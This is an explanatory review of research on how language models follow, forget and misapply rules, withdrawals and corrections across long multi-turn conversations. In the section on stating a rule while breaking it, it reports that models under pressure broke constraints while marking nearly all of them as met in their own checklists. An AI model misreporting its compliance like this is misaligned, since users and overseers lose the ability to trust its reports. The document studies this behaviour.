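The SEQUOR benchmark, by Canaverde and colleagues, contains 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They took the rules, such as writing snarky replies or avoiding pronouns, from real chats with assistants and removed any that models tended to follow without being asked. In each turn a simulated user asks a new everyday question, and another model judges whether the reply obeys the rules. Eleven models were tested under five regimes. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth in four of those regimes.

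| Rules in force | Average fall | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three, all from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then a second and a third, five or ten turns apart | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives much smaller figures of more than 11% for a single rule, more than 40% for several rules and more than 9% for the mixture. These seem to describe the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rather than the average.

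The 63% also overstates how much each rule weakened. A reply passes only if it obeys every rule in force, and in this regime the number of rules grows from one to three. Suppose a model given a single rule obeys it in 90% of replies at the first turn and 64% at the fiftieth. If it obeyed each of three such rules independently of the others, it would obey all three in 0.64³, or 26%, of replies at the fiftieth turn. The score would fall from 90% to 26%, even though the model would still obey each rule in 64% of replies, as often as if that were the only rule.

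Real models do somewhat better than they would if they followed each rule independently, because their successes tend to coincide. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks with one to three formatting rules. The models followed between 33% and 40% of individual rules, whether a task had one, two or three. They passed 33.4% of the tasks with one rule and 12.5% of those with three, compared with about 6% at most if successes had been independent. Adding rules therefore lowered the overall score without making any one rule harder to follow.

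In a check, the judge also wrongly failed 11.5% of replies written to obey a rule. If its mistakes were independent, a model that obeyed every rule would score about 88% with one rule and 69% with three. These mistakes would make single-rule scores decline over a conversation only if the judge made more of them in later turns.

But compounding cannot explain one result, because the number of rules was the same. Models did worse with three rules introduced one at a time than with three introduced together, starting at the eleventh turn in the five-turn version and the twenty-first in the ten-turn version. Two of the rules introduced one at a time were more recent, which should have helped if rules simply weaken with age. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones.

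The model may also be imitating its earlier replies. By the time the third rule arrives, the context contains ten or twenty replies written under only one or two rules. A tester could check for imitation by rewriting those replies to follow all three.

Truncation may also contribute to some of the declines. When a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, the test software dropped the oldest part, which could include a rule from the first turn. Truncation cannot explain the decline in the random mixture, where every rule in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

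### When a new rule replaces the old one

In the fifth regime, where the user keeps replacing the rule, average accuracy recovered at each replacement but then often fell faster than after the first turn. Canaverde and colleagues do not explain why.

This pattern only partly resembles release from proactive interference followed by a new build-up. The recovery is similar, since people's recall improves when the category of items changes, and a rule drawn at random will usually concern something different from the last one. But recall in the human experiments gets worse because each trial adds more items of the same kind, whereas here no new rule arrives between replacements, so the interference load stays the same while accuracy falls. Load also had no visible effect at the moment of replacement. When the rule changed every five turns, nine old rules had accumulated by turn 46, yet accuracy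 still returned to its starting level at each change.

Interference could still explain the decline if a new rule starts with an advantage over the old ones and then loses it. Dokme and Heck found such a shift when they measured updated values. Models relied less on the new mention four turns after the change. Under this explanation, the first rule in a conversation should fade more slowly than later ones because it has no earlier rule to compete with, and it did fade more slowly.

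In the test, later rules started high and declined fast, but if the spread of attention over a growing context were the only cause, they would start low and decline slowly. Suppose every turn adds the same amount of text and all text attracts attention equally. A rule from turn 1 loses 90% of its share of attention by turn 10, because the context has grown tenfold. A rule from turn 41 loses only 18% by turn 50, because the context has grown only from 41 turns to 50.

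Adding a preference for the newest message solves this problem without assuming that rules compete. The model follows a rule well while it is in the newest message, however long the conversation is. One turn later, the rule loses that advantage. A rule given early still has little other text to compete with at that point, but one given at turn 42 is one line among forty turns of text, so accuracy drops more.

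The benchmark can help separate these two explanations because all its regimes use the same questions. If only recency and length matter, models should follow a replacement rule at least as well as they follow a single rule given in the first turn, measured at the same point in the conversation, because the replacement is more recent. If old rules interfere, models could follow the replacement less well. Interference also predicts that models will return to the previous rule when they make errors, but the benchmark doesn't show whether this happens because it scores only the rules in force.

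A better control would introduce the first rule at turn 11, after ten turns with no rule. The conversation would be as long as one in which a rule is replaced at turn 11, but there would be no earlier rule. If accuracy still fell faster than it does after a rule given in the first turn, an earlier rule could not be the cause.

### Fading within ten turns

Results from other tests are mixed on whether rules weaken in shorter conversations. Varshney and Yadav ran 240 dialogues of four to eight turns with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The rules included writing in capitals, staying under a word limit and ending with a set phrase. Persistence, the share of rules obeyed, was 0.887 at the first turn and 0.653 at the eighth. This measure avoids the all-or-nothing scoring that inflates SEQUOR's declines.

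The drop still reflects several causes. The dialogues began with one or two rules and could have up to three, so later turns often had more rules as well as older ones. Every dialogue also changed or withdrew at least one rule, and half included an unrelated request. The figure for the eighth turn comes only from the longest dialogues. The curve is good evidence that a small model follows current rules less well as such dialogues proceed, but it does not separate the effect of the number of turns from these other factors.

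Xu and colleagues found no such decline. In their conversations of four to ten user turns, models obeyed rules from the opening message as often as rules stated just before the final reply, and conversation length made no detectable difference. The researchers scored only the final reply. Across all 14 models, the success rate on individual format rules was only 37.5%, but that was high enough for a decline to show.

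Two differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues never changed or withdrew a rule, so their conversations contained no outdated instructions to compete with the current ones. They also wrote the earlier assistant replies in advance, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and gave every model the same ones, so a model could not be misled by its own earlier mistakes. If fading depends on outdated rules or a model's own mistakes, this test would not detect it.

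Task selection may also have hidden some fading. Xu and colleagues kept a conversation only if, at its end, a strong model could obey all the rules in at least one of eight attempts. This filter was needed to ensure that the tasks were possible, but it would also remove conversations in which the earlier text made the rules unusually hard to follow.

Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, tested a complaint from people who write software with AI that a rule they had established disappeared when the model rewrote a file for another purpose. In each trial, Sato asked for a small shopping-cart program, then told the model to store all money as whole cents and never as decimals. The third message made an unrelated request for a function listing the three most expensive items, and the fourth asked for the complete program.

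Sato ran ten trials each on Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5. The rule survived in all 15 trials that could test whether it would. Of the other five, two had faulty records, in one the model started following the rule a turn late, and in two the model said the program still followed the rule but did not print the program. In seven of the 15, the model rewrote the entire program while carrying out the unrelated request. Sato then tried a more disruptive request, to rename and reorganise the program, and the rule survived in all eight trials where the model had followed it at first.

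With so few trials, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 18% for the first request and 31% for the second. The test was also easier than a chat often is, because once the model had converted the program to whole cents, it could keep the rule by copying its latest version. This is like asking for a corrected sales report again, which is much easier than asking for next month's. Sato's result makes it unlikely that one unrelated request regularly displaces a rule in current models, but it doesn't show what happens after dozens of turns or in a project with many files.

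### Decline without a correction

Performance can also fall over several turns when the user never corrects anything. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received each complete instruction at once. Putting the same pieces into a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop.

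The models lost more reliability than ability. Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. Scores near the top of the range fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The same model could finish a task in one conversation and fail it in another with the same information.

The pieces of an instruction do not contradict one another, so interference between the user's old and new instructions cannot explain the loss. But a later piece can still conflict with an answer the model has already given. In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two of them melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. The outdated answer remains in the context,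 even though the user never took anything back. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame misunderstanding instead. When an early answer rests on a wrong assumption, the simulated users don't object but supply the next fragment, which a model may take as a sign that its assumption was right. On this view, the old answer keeps its influence because the model treats it as accepted by the user, not because the model fails to select the newer information. An explicit correction should remove much of this ambiguity. When Guo and colleagues labelled an old preference as no longer current, models made far fewer mistakes.

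Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone, because some of the information about what the user means is not in the conversation. Newer models do slightly better. In a retest by Laban's team, reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming tasks. Laban suspects that losses would be steeper with users who change their minds than with these simulated users, who only add details.

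Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much the model's own replies contribute to the loss. They first repeated the comparison with five models and found losses from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took the finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

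Deleting all of the model's old replies raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering roughly a seventh of the average loss of about 0.19. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where earlier replies presumably contained useful code. Among tasks graded pass or fail, half of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures. Old replies can therefore mislead a model, but they can also contain work that it needs.

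In a smaller comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the old replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or enough repetitions of it to match the original word count. Scores rose by 0.069 and 0.068 respectively, so the harm did not come from the length of the old replies.

These results also bear on attention decay, the spread-attention explanation applied to early instructions. If this explanation is right, instructions in the system prompt should weaken most, because a developer places them before the conversation begins. Attention decay doesn't require conflicting instructions, so it could explain the decline in SEQUOR when there is only one rule.

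Other results fit this explanation less well. Xu and colleagues found no penalty for older rules within ten turns, and the models in SEQUOR did worse with three rules when two of them were more recent. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, and found that a reply's distance from the final request was almost unrelated to how much replacing it helped or harmed. In Qwen3-14B, the only model they examined internally, how much attention a reply received did not predict whether replacing it would help. Although they studied old replies rather than old rules, this result is a reason not to assume that text matters in proportion to the attention it gets.

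### Stating a rule while breaking it

If a model breaks a rule because it cannot pick the rule out of the context, it should also have trouble stating the rule. Kruthof (2026) tested this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, using 38 research briefs. Each brief listed five to eight firm constraints, such as a resource limit, and some approaches to avoid. Seven models wrote proposals and revised them over six turns. In one condition the user only said "Continue", and in another the user pressed for changes, such as a more novel design or an additional component.

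After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and some of the errors occurred only because a length limit cut off the answers. The proposals still often departed from the constraints.

Kruthof counted how often a model under pressure restated the brief correctly but failed to fully meet at least one constraint in its final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but pressure lowered overall adherence under both judges.

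Claude Opus 4.6 rated about nine in ten of the proposals that fell short as mild failures, in which the model had stretched a constraint but not clearly broken it. Human raters were stricter. They and a model judge both made the same 486 checks of single constraints. The human raters found 27 clear violations and 34 stretched constraints, while the judge found no clear violations and 26 stretched constraints. The human raters marked at least one violation in 7.7% of the proposals that models wrote in a single turn and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

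The models did not report these departures. Each proposal was supposed to end with a checklist of constraints. Of the 229 checklist entries for constraints that the judge considered unmet, the models marked 223 as met and flagged none as a problem.

This pattern counts against competition at recall and fits continued influence better. But Kruthof's users did not retract anything. The constraints were in force from the start, so no earlier claim remained to influence the proposals. A model can evidently know a rule and break it for reasons unrelated to outdated content, so a correct restatement followed by a wrong reply is not enough to diagnose continued influence.

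A more likely cause is the conflict between the brief and the latest request. Adding a component to a design can strain a fixed budget, and the model may favour the newer request. The timing supports this. Kruthof had each turn scored separately for two models. The share of Gemini Flash-Lite's proposals that did not fully meet the constraints jumped from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second, when the pressure began, and then rose only to 86.8% by the fifth. The rate did not jump this way when the user said "Continue". GPT-5.4 received the same demands, but its rate never rose above 21.1%.

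## Withdrawn rules and rejected proposals that still shape answers

Models sometimes act on a withdrawn rule or a rejected proposal, even though neither requires them to do anything new. After a rule is withdrawn, the model only has to stop following it, and after a proposal is rejected, the model only has to continue as before. A switch from dollars to euros, by contrast, requires the model to use a different currency.

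### Cancelled helper functions

Zhu tested withdrawn rules on 67 small programming tasks. In each script, the user set a task, such as writing a function that makes palindromes, then sent two, five or eight messages, each asking for an extra helper function with a particular name. The helpers could be empty. The user then cancelled the second helper by name and asked the model to keep the program lean. Some scripts included unrelated requests, such as a note on the program's running time, between the helper requests and the cancellation. The model relapsed if its program still defined the cancelled helper. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relapsed.

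| Helpers requested | Cancelled straight away | Cancelled after unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, relapsed in none of their 600 and 594 programs, respectively, so their true relapse rates are probably below about 0.5%.

The scripts contained only the user's messages, and the model wrote a single program at the end, so imitation of its own earlier replies cannot explain these relapses.

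The steep rise with the number of helpers may not be an effect of interference load, though it resembles one. The other helpers were not old versions of the cancelled one. They were still in force, and the model had to define them. The requests were also identical except for the names, so the test cannot separate the effect of the number of rules from that of their similarity. If the model had confused the names, it would often have left out a valid helper and kept the cancelled one. That seems to have been rare, because Zhu found almost no failures to follow the rules in force in a pilot study, while relapse ranged from 10% to 65%. The model seems more likely to have written out the whole list of helpers, including the cancelled one.

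A tester could check this by replacing six of the eight helper requests with other kinds of rules, such as a limit on line length. If the relapse rate stayed near 40%, the cause would be the total number of rules. If it fell to about 1%, the cause would be the long list of similar requests.

The cancelled helper's position may matter too. The user always cancelled the second helper, which came last in the shortest scripts but had six more requests after it in the longest. Unrelated requests before the cancellation more than doubled the relapse rate when there were five helpers but made almost no difference when there were two, so distance alone is not enough to raise the rate. In people, a longer gap between the old material and the new usually reduces proactive interference, so Qwen3-8B showed the reverse of the human pattern.

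In one program, the model defined the cancelled helper `verify_bounds`, described it as "no longer needed", and then told the user it had removed the function. This resembles continued influence, because the model had evidently found the correction. But the description comes after the function's name, so the model may have chosen the wrong name first and picked up the cancellation only afterwards, when it could no longer delete what it had written. The helper was also empty and had no role in explaining anything, so the mental-model account does not explain why it survived.

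### Whether withdrawals fade

Relapse in Zhu's test did not detectably rise in the turns after the withdrawal. The estimated difference in relapse between the longest and shortest waits was –1.7 percentage points (plausible range –7.5 to +3.6). The longest wait was only eight turns, so a slower change could still occur in longer conversations.

Varshney and Yadav found a similarly flat curve in a different kind of test. Llama 3.1 8B relapsed on 9–13% of withdrawn or replaced rules at every turn after a change, with no trend, even though its persistence fell steadily over the same dialogues. The user never had more than three rules in force, and they were of different kinds, so relapse does not require a long list of similar rules. The model's earlier replies were in the context, so imitation of them may have contributed.

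"Fade" therefore describes what happens to rules in force well, but over these few turns a withdrawal fails, on average, about as often in the first reply as in later ones.

A correction could still seem to fade even if its effect stayed constant. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of following a withdrawn rule in each reply, regardless of what it did before. Over five replies, 31% of users would see the model comply with the withdrawal in its first reply and relapse in a later one. Real relapses probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure.

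Relapses can also become more frequent even if no withdrawal weakens. Varshney and Yadav report the share of withdrawn rules that a reply still follows, and the number of withdrawn rules grows as the user makes more changes. If that share stayed at 10%, a conversation with one withdrawn rule would average one relapse per ten replies, and a conversation with three would average three relapses.

Neither study shows whether the effect of withdrawing a rule changes within a single conversation. Zhu's model wrote only one program per conversation, and Varshney and Yadav average over rules that the user withdrew at different times. An average could stay flat even if some withdrawals stopped working while others started to work late. Testing this would require following the same withdrawn rule from one reply to the next.

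### A purchase with two possible answers

In the studies above, the user withdrew rules that had once applied. Chen and colleagues also tested proposals that never took effect. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and software tool use. A simulated user reveals each task a piece at a time, and only the final answer counts.

One of them is the four-bag purchase mentioned earlier, in which a chef buys onions in 50-pound bags at $1.50 a pound. The user first asks how much the chef spent, and then says that there were four bags. At this point the conversation continues in one of four ways:

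- **No interruption.** The user goes on to the weight and the price.
- **Neutral questions.** The user asks how the number of bags enters the calculation, and why it matters.
- **Accepted change.** The user suggests two bags, asks whether this makes sense, and then says, "Let it change as proposed."
- **Rejected change.** The user makes the same suggestion and then says, "Ignore that revision."

In the last three versions, the user gives the weight and the price afterwards. The right answer is $300 (4 × 50 × $1.50), except after the accepted change, when it is $150 (2 × 50 × $1.50). Chen and colleagues also put most versions into a single message. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models.

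| Version | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Neutral questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| Accepted change | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Rejected change | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Spreading the task over several turns causes by far the largest loss, 36 points. A rejected proposal lowers the score by another 8.1 points, but two neutral questions already lower it by 4.4, so more than half of that loss may come from any interruption. The models solved 90.9% of the changed tasks when the user asked for the changed version from the start, in one message, so the changed tasks were not much harder in themselves.

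The averages hide large differences between types of task. The next table averages the published scores of the eight models separately for each type.

| Type of task | No interruption | Neutral questions | Accepted change | Rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.1% | 62.0% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| Database queries | 38.7% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 31.8% |
| Software tools | 45.6% | 41.5% | 41.8% | 40.9% |
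| Programming | 74.8% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 65.0% |

In mathematics, rejected proposals lowered scores by 9 points more than neutral questions did, and in database queries by 7 points more. The two had almost the same effect in tool use, and in programming the rejected proposals did slightly less harm. The programming proposals only changed the name of a function, which the models usually handled well. The neutral questions are a poor baseline for programming because they were more disruptive than one would expect, especially for Claude Sonnet 5. Its programming score fell from 88% to 58% after the questions but only to 81% after a rejected proposal.

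The content of the wrong answers gives more direct evidence that old text influences later answers. Across ten models, Chen and colleagues examined tasks that a model solved without an interruption but failed after a rejected proposal. The rejected content appeared in 446 of these 748 wrong answers, or 60%. When the user had accepted the change, the replaced content appeared in 201 of 649 new errors, or 31%.

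Even strong models applied rejected proposals and kept using values that had been replaced. In one problem, two people each complete 20 tasks, one earning $0.80 per task and the other $0.50. The user suggested changing $0.80 to $0.90 and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90 anyway and gave a difference of $8 instead of $6. In another problem, the user accepted an increase in a car payment from 20% to 21% of a $2,400 pay cheque, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept using 20%.

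The percentages probably overstate how often the old content caused the error. The check counted any appearance of that content in the final response, including in explanations and code comments, and Chen and colleagues do not report how often it appeared in correct answers. For example, the check would count a response in which the model writes "four bags, not two" and then makes an arithmetic mistake.

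### When the newer value is the wrong one

The accepted and rejected changes test different kinds of interference, a distinction Chen and colleagues do not discuss. After an accepted change, the newer value is valid, so a model that uses the older one shows proactive interference. After a rejected change, the older value is still valid. If the model calculates with the rejected two bags instead of the original four, newer material has displaced older material, which is retroactive interference.

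In this benchmark, retroactive interference does more harm than proactive interference. The models scored 2.5 points lower after a rejected change than after an accepted one, and the wrong value appeared in more than twice as many new errors. Chattaraj and Raj found the opposite with long lists, where older values interfered more in all 39 models. The benchmark result is closer to the human pattern soon after learning.

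The difference in accuracy is not very robust. Six of the eight models did worse after a rejection than after an acceptance, but DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash did better. Qwen3-8B had the largest gap, about 14 points, and without it the average difference would shrink to about 1 point. The pattern in the errors is more consistent, with rejected content appearing in a larger share of new errors than replaced content did in all ten models.

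A preference for the latest value could reconcile these results with those from the lists. Neither "Ignore that revision" nor "Let it change as proposed" repeats a number, so the last number in the context is the proposed one. In the bags example, that number is two, although the correct answer after the rejection is four. A model that always used the latest number would therefore be right whenever a change was accepted and wrong whenever it was rejected. In the lists, the same preference worked well when there were few old values and failed only when there were many. With a single competing value, it should still be strong enough to favour the wrong answer after a rejected change.

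A tester could check this by having the user say, "Ignore that revision and keep four bags." The latest number would then be correct in both versions. If the extra harm from rejections disappeared, recency would be the likely cause.

The model's own replies might also matter, but both rejected and accepted proposals lowered accuracy without them. When the user asks whether two bags would make sense, the model answers before the user decides. It may approve the idea or even calculate a cost, and that answer stays in the context. The single-message versions contain no such reply, yet a rejected proposal still lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and an accepted one lowered it by 5.7 points compared with stating the changed task directly.

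The mental-model account of continued influence predicts little harm here. The suggestion of two bags explains nothing else in the problem, and once the user rejects it, the original four bags can replace it. Competition between two numbers for the same role fits better.

### More rejections and later talk

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the user keeps proposing and rejecting changes to the same requirement. They used 372 of the tasks and four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each added exchange contained two user messages, either two neutral questions or a new proposal and then its rejection.

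| Added exchanges | Neutral questions | Rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 39.5% | 26.8% |

Four rejected proposals lowered the score by 20.8 points, while four neutral exchanges lowered it by 8.1, so the extra length explains only part of the drop. The first rejection lowered the score by 15.4 points, the second by another 5, and the third and fourth together by almost nothing.

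This levelling off does not fit well with the competition formula, in which every new proposal adds an equally strong competitor. When fitted to the drop after one rejection, the formula predicts about 16% after four, but the actual figure is 27%. The curve looks more like human interference, which also levels off, than like the steady decline in the list experiments, though the cause may be different. Some tasks may be much easier to derail than others. The first rejection would then derail most of the vulnerable ones, and later rejections would have little further effect.

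In a further test, the user accepted or rejected one change and then asked only neutral questions. After four such exchanges, accuracy fell from 31.4% to 28.7% when the user had rejected the change, and from 40.9% to 37.4% when the user had accepted it.

Neutral talk did less harm after a decision than in a conversation without one, whereas it should have done more if decisions had less effect as the conversation went on. The same number of neutral exchanges lowered scores by 8.1 points when the user had not proposed anything. Scores after a decision were already lower, so they had less room to fall, but the proportional loss was also only about half as large (9% compared with 17%). This agrees with the flat relapse curves, although a test that scores only final answers cannot show which errors were relapses.

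### Plain revisions in stronger models

A clearly worded change to a value does little harm to strong models' accuracy. Tack and colleagues tested revisions separately from other kinds of change, revising two values in each conversation. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 97% in mathematics, from 80% to 77% in database queries and from 65% to 61% in web research, but rose from 86% to 90% in software engineering. There were only 50 to 200 problems of each type, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Switching to a related task twice did much more harm, lowering the mathematics score to 87.5%.

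Revisions may have done less harm than the accepted changes in Intent-Eval partly because of their wording. The simulated user began a correction with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that" and then stated the new value. In Intent-Eval, the user first suggested the value as a question and accepted it in the next message, so the model had to combine the two messages.

Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1, at the end of each turn, what the user currently wanted. In conversations with two revisions, it answered correctly 96% of the time and solved 96.5% of the mathematics problems. In conversations with two switches of task, the figures were 82% and 87%. Under continued influence, a model should state the current request correctly more often than it acts on it, but GPT 5.1 did not do so in either kind of conversation.

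Withdrawing a condition may be harder for a model than replacing it. In *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a database query and then rewrote it after the user changed the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both queries right in 47.7% of conversations when the user replaced a value and in 44.2% when the user dropped a condition. GPT-5.4 got both right in 43.2% and 36.8%, respectively. But Qwen-Max did better with dropped conditions, and the two kinds of change used different database questions, which may account for the differences.

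### Different routes to the same specification

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by keeping the final request the same and varying only how the user arrived at it. It gave each of five tasks from real software projects to 14 combinations of a model and an agent program. In one task, the software had to report an error if a required password was missing but return a default value if an optional one was missing. The direct version stated both rules once. In another version, the user first asked for the old behaviour and then replaced it with these rules. Other versions repeated the final rules, split them over several messages, or added a temporary rule and then cancelled it.

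The agents saw the whole history before they started and worked on a fresh copy of the software, so no earlier attempt could mislead them. They succeeded in 78.8% of the direct runs and 78.7% of the others on average. Replaced and cancelled rules did no harm overall. The success rate was 81.1% with replaced rules and 80.3% with cancelled ones.

Wu and colleagues stress a different result, from comparing runs of the same agent on the same task. They found 100 sets of runs in which the direct version succeeded and all four other versions produced a valid result. In 35 of these sets, at least one of the four failed. One agent, for example, kept the old behaviour for missing passwords after the user had replaced it.

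But agents vary from run to run, so some sets would include a failure even if the user's messages were the same every time. If each run had an independent 90% chance of success, four further runs would include at least one failure 34% of the time. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the direct version in this way to measure how much of the 35% is due to chance. Their breakdown is also evidence against stale content as the cause, since simply repeating the final rules led to 19 failures, compared with 13 for cancelled rules, 11 for split ones and 8 for replaced ones. They conclude that the results do not show that interference or stale memory is the cause.

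### Many changes at once

Strong models do much worse when a conversation contains a lot of stale content. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned 125 tasks into conversations in which the user replaced values and withdrew extra conditions. They included only extra conditions that would make the answer wrong if obeyed. The lightest version had at most one replaced value per requirement and one withdrawn condition per conversation. Both limits were three in the medium version and five in the heaviest. The table shows how often three of the eight models gave a fully correct answer.

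| Model | Final request in one message | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Heavier versions were also longer. To test whether length was the cause, Zhang and colleagues wrote conversations with the same number of turns, but in which the user gave the whole final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734 for these conversations, 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for conversations with changes.

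Length alone therefore did little harm, but this comparison overstates the effect of stale content, because the conversations with changes also revealed the task gradually. Laban and colleagues showed that revealing a task gradually lowers performance even when the user never changes anything. The decline from the light to the heavy version is better evidence for the effect of stale content, because both reveal the same tasks gradually.

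This is compatible with Zhu's result, in which stronger models never defined the cancelled helper, because the tasks differed. Zhu's models only had to leave out one empty function, after a message that named it. In the heavy conversations, a model had to work out the current state of several requirements and then use them to solve a problem, and one outdated value could make the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of replaced values and withdrawn conditions together, so their results do not show which caused more errors.

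## Retracted facts and the conclusions built on them

When a user retracts a fact, the model has to reconsider every conclusion based on it. This kind of correction is the closest to the warehouse-fire experiments, in which people learned that the closet was empty and still blamed the paint. No published study seems to have given language models the warehouse story or a new story of the same design, so the evidence on continued influence in models is indirect. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) cites Johnson and Seifert's work, but it concerns false claims models learned in training, not claims a user withdrew.

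### Withdrawing the reason for an answer

The most relevant experiment is the priority puzzle by Park and colleagues. The user withdraws candidate B's priority, so the answer now depends on the highest score, and then asks the same question again.

The puzzle has two versions. In one, B also has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same. In the other, B has swapped scores with another candidate, so the answer should change. The table shows what a model would answer under each of three strategies.

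| Strategy after the withdrawal | A: 7, B: 9, C: 5 | A: 9, B: 7, C: 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all three scores | B (right) | A (right) |
| Repeat the first answer | B (right) | B (wrong) |
| Leave B out and take the best of the rest | A (wrong) | A (right) |

Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters nearly always answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change but only 46.7% of those where it should stay.

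The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model can get these cases right by leaving B out. OLMo-3-7B scored 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay, which is almost exactly what always leaving B out would produce. Qwen3-32B scored 100% and 97.8%, so an open model can solve the puzzle.

Letting the models write a short reason before the second answer raised their average accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same, and left it at 91.8% when the answer should change. Even then, OLMo-2-7B and Mistral 7B were right in only 13.4% and 9.0% of the cases where the answer should stay the same, while the other eight models averaged 90%.

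The written reasons show how some errors arise. In one case, S had priority and a score of 837, while X scored 774 and U scored 701. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma 3 27B correctly stated that the highest score now decided the choice, but then chose X as the highest scorer at 774. It had treated S's loss of priority as removal from the contest.

### Logic problems and movements

Park and colleagues also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems. Simple examples show what each one tests:

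- **FOLIO:** Every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, and Anna is a teacher. Milo is still an animal if the user withdraws Anna's job, but the answer becomes "unknown" if the user withdraws the statement that Milo is a cat.
- **ProofWriter:** Anne is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet. Anne is still quiet if the user withdraws only one of these facts about her, but not provably so if the user withdraws both.
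- **bAbI:** Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden. If the user withdraws the second move, Mary is in the kitchen.

The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models. They always gave their first answer without reasoning.

| Problems | First answer | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
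| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

FOLIO shows the same pattern as the priority puzzle. When the answer should change, it always changes to "unknown", and the models did better on these cases than on the original questions. Many of them probably answered "unknown" after almost any withdrawal. ProofWriter was hard throughout. When the answer should stay the same, the models scored 28.6%, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

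bAbI was an exception to the pattern, because without reasoning the models did worse there when the answer should change. The gap came from four of the ten models, and the other six did at least as well in that case. With reasoning, the gap disappeared. A model that still answers "garden" may be relying on the withdrawn report, as in continued influence. But the scores do not separate "garden" from other wrong answers, and the user's withdrawal repeats the word "garden", so the model may be copying the last location it read. Interference is also possible, because withdrawing the latest move makes the older location current again, and the newer one could displace it, as the rejected proposals did in the bags problem.

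### Too much change instead of too little

In continued influence, people change their conclusions too little after a retraction, whereas the models in the priority puzzle and FOLIO mostly changed theirs too much, dropping answers that the remaining evidence still supported. In the priority puzzle, continued influence could show up only where the retraction should change the answer, because a model that still relied on B's priority would answer B. Only 6.9% of the answers in those cases were wrong for any reason, and nearly two-thirds of those errors came from one small model, Gemma 3 4B.

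This does not show that models are immune to continued influence. The puzzle's rule already covers the case where nobody has priority, so the puzzle lacks the gap that the mental-model account requires. People might therefore show little continued influence in this puzzle too. Park and colleagues tested only models, so there is no human score for comparison.

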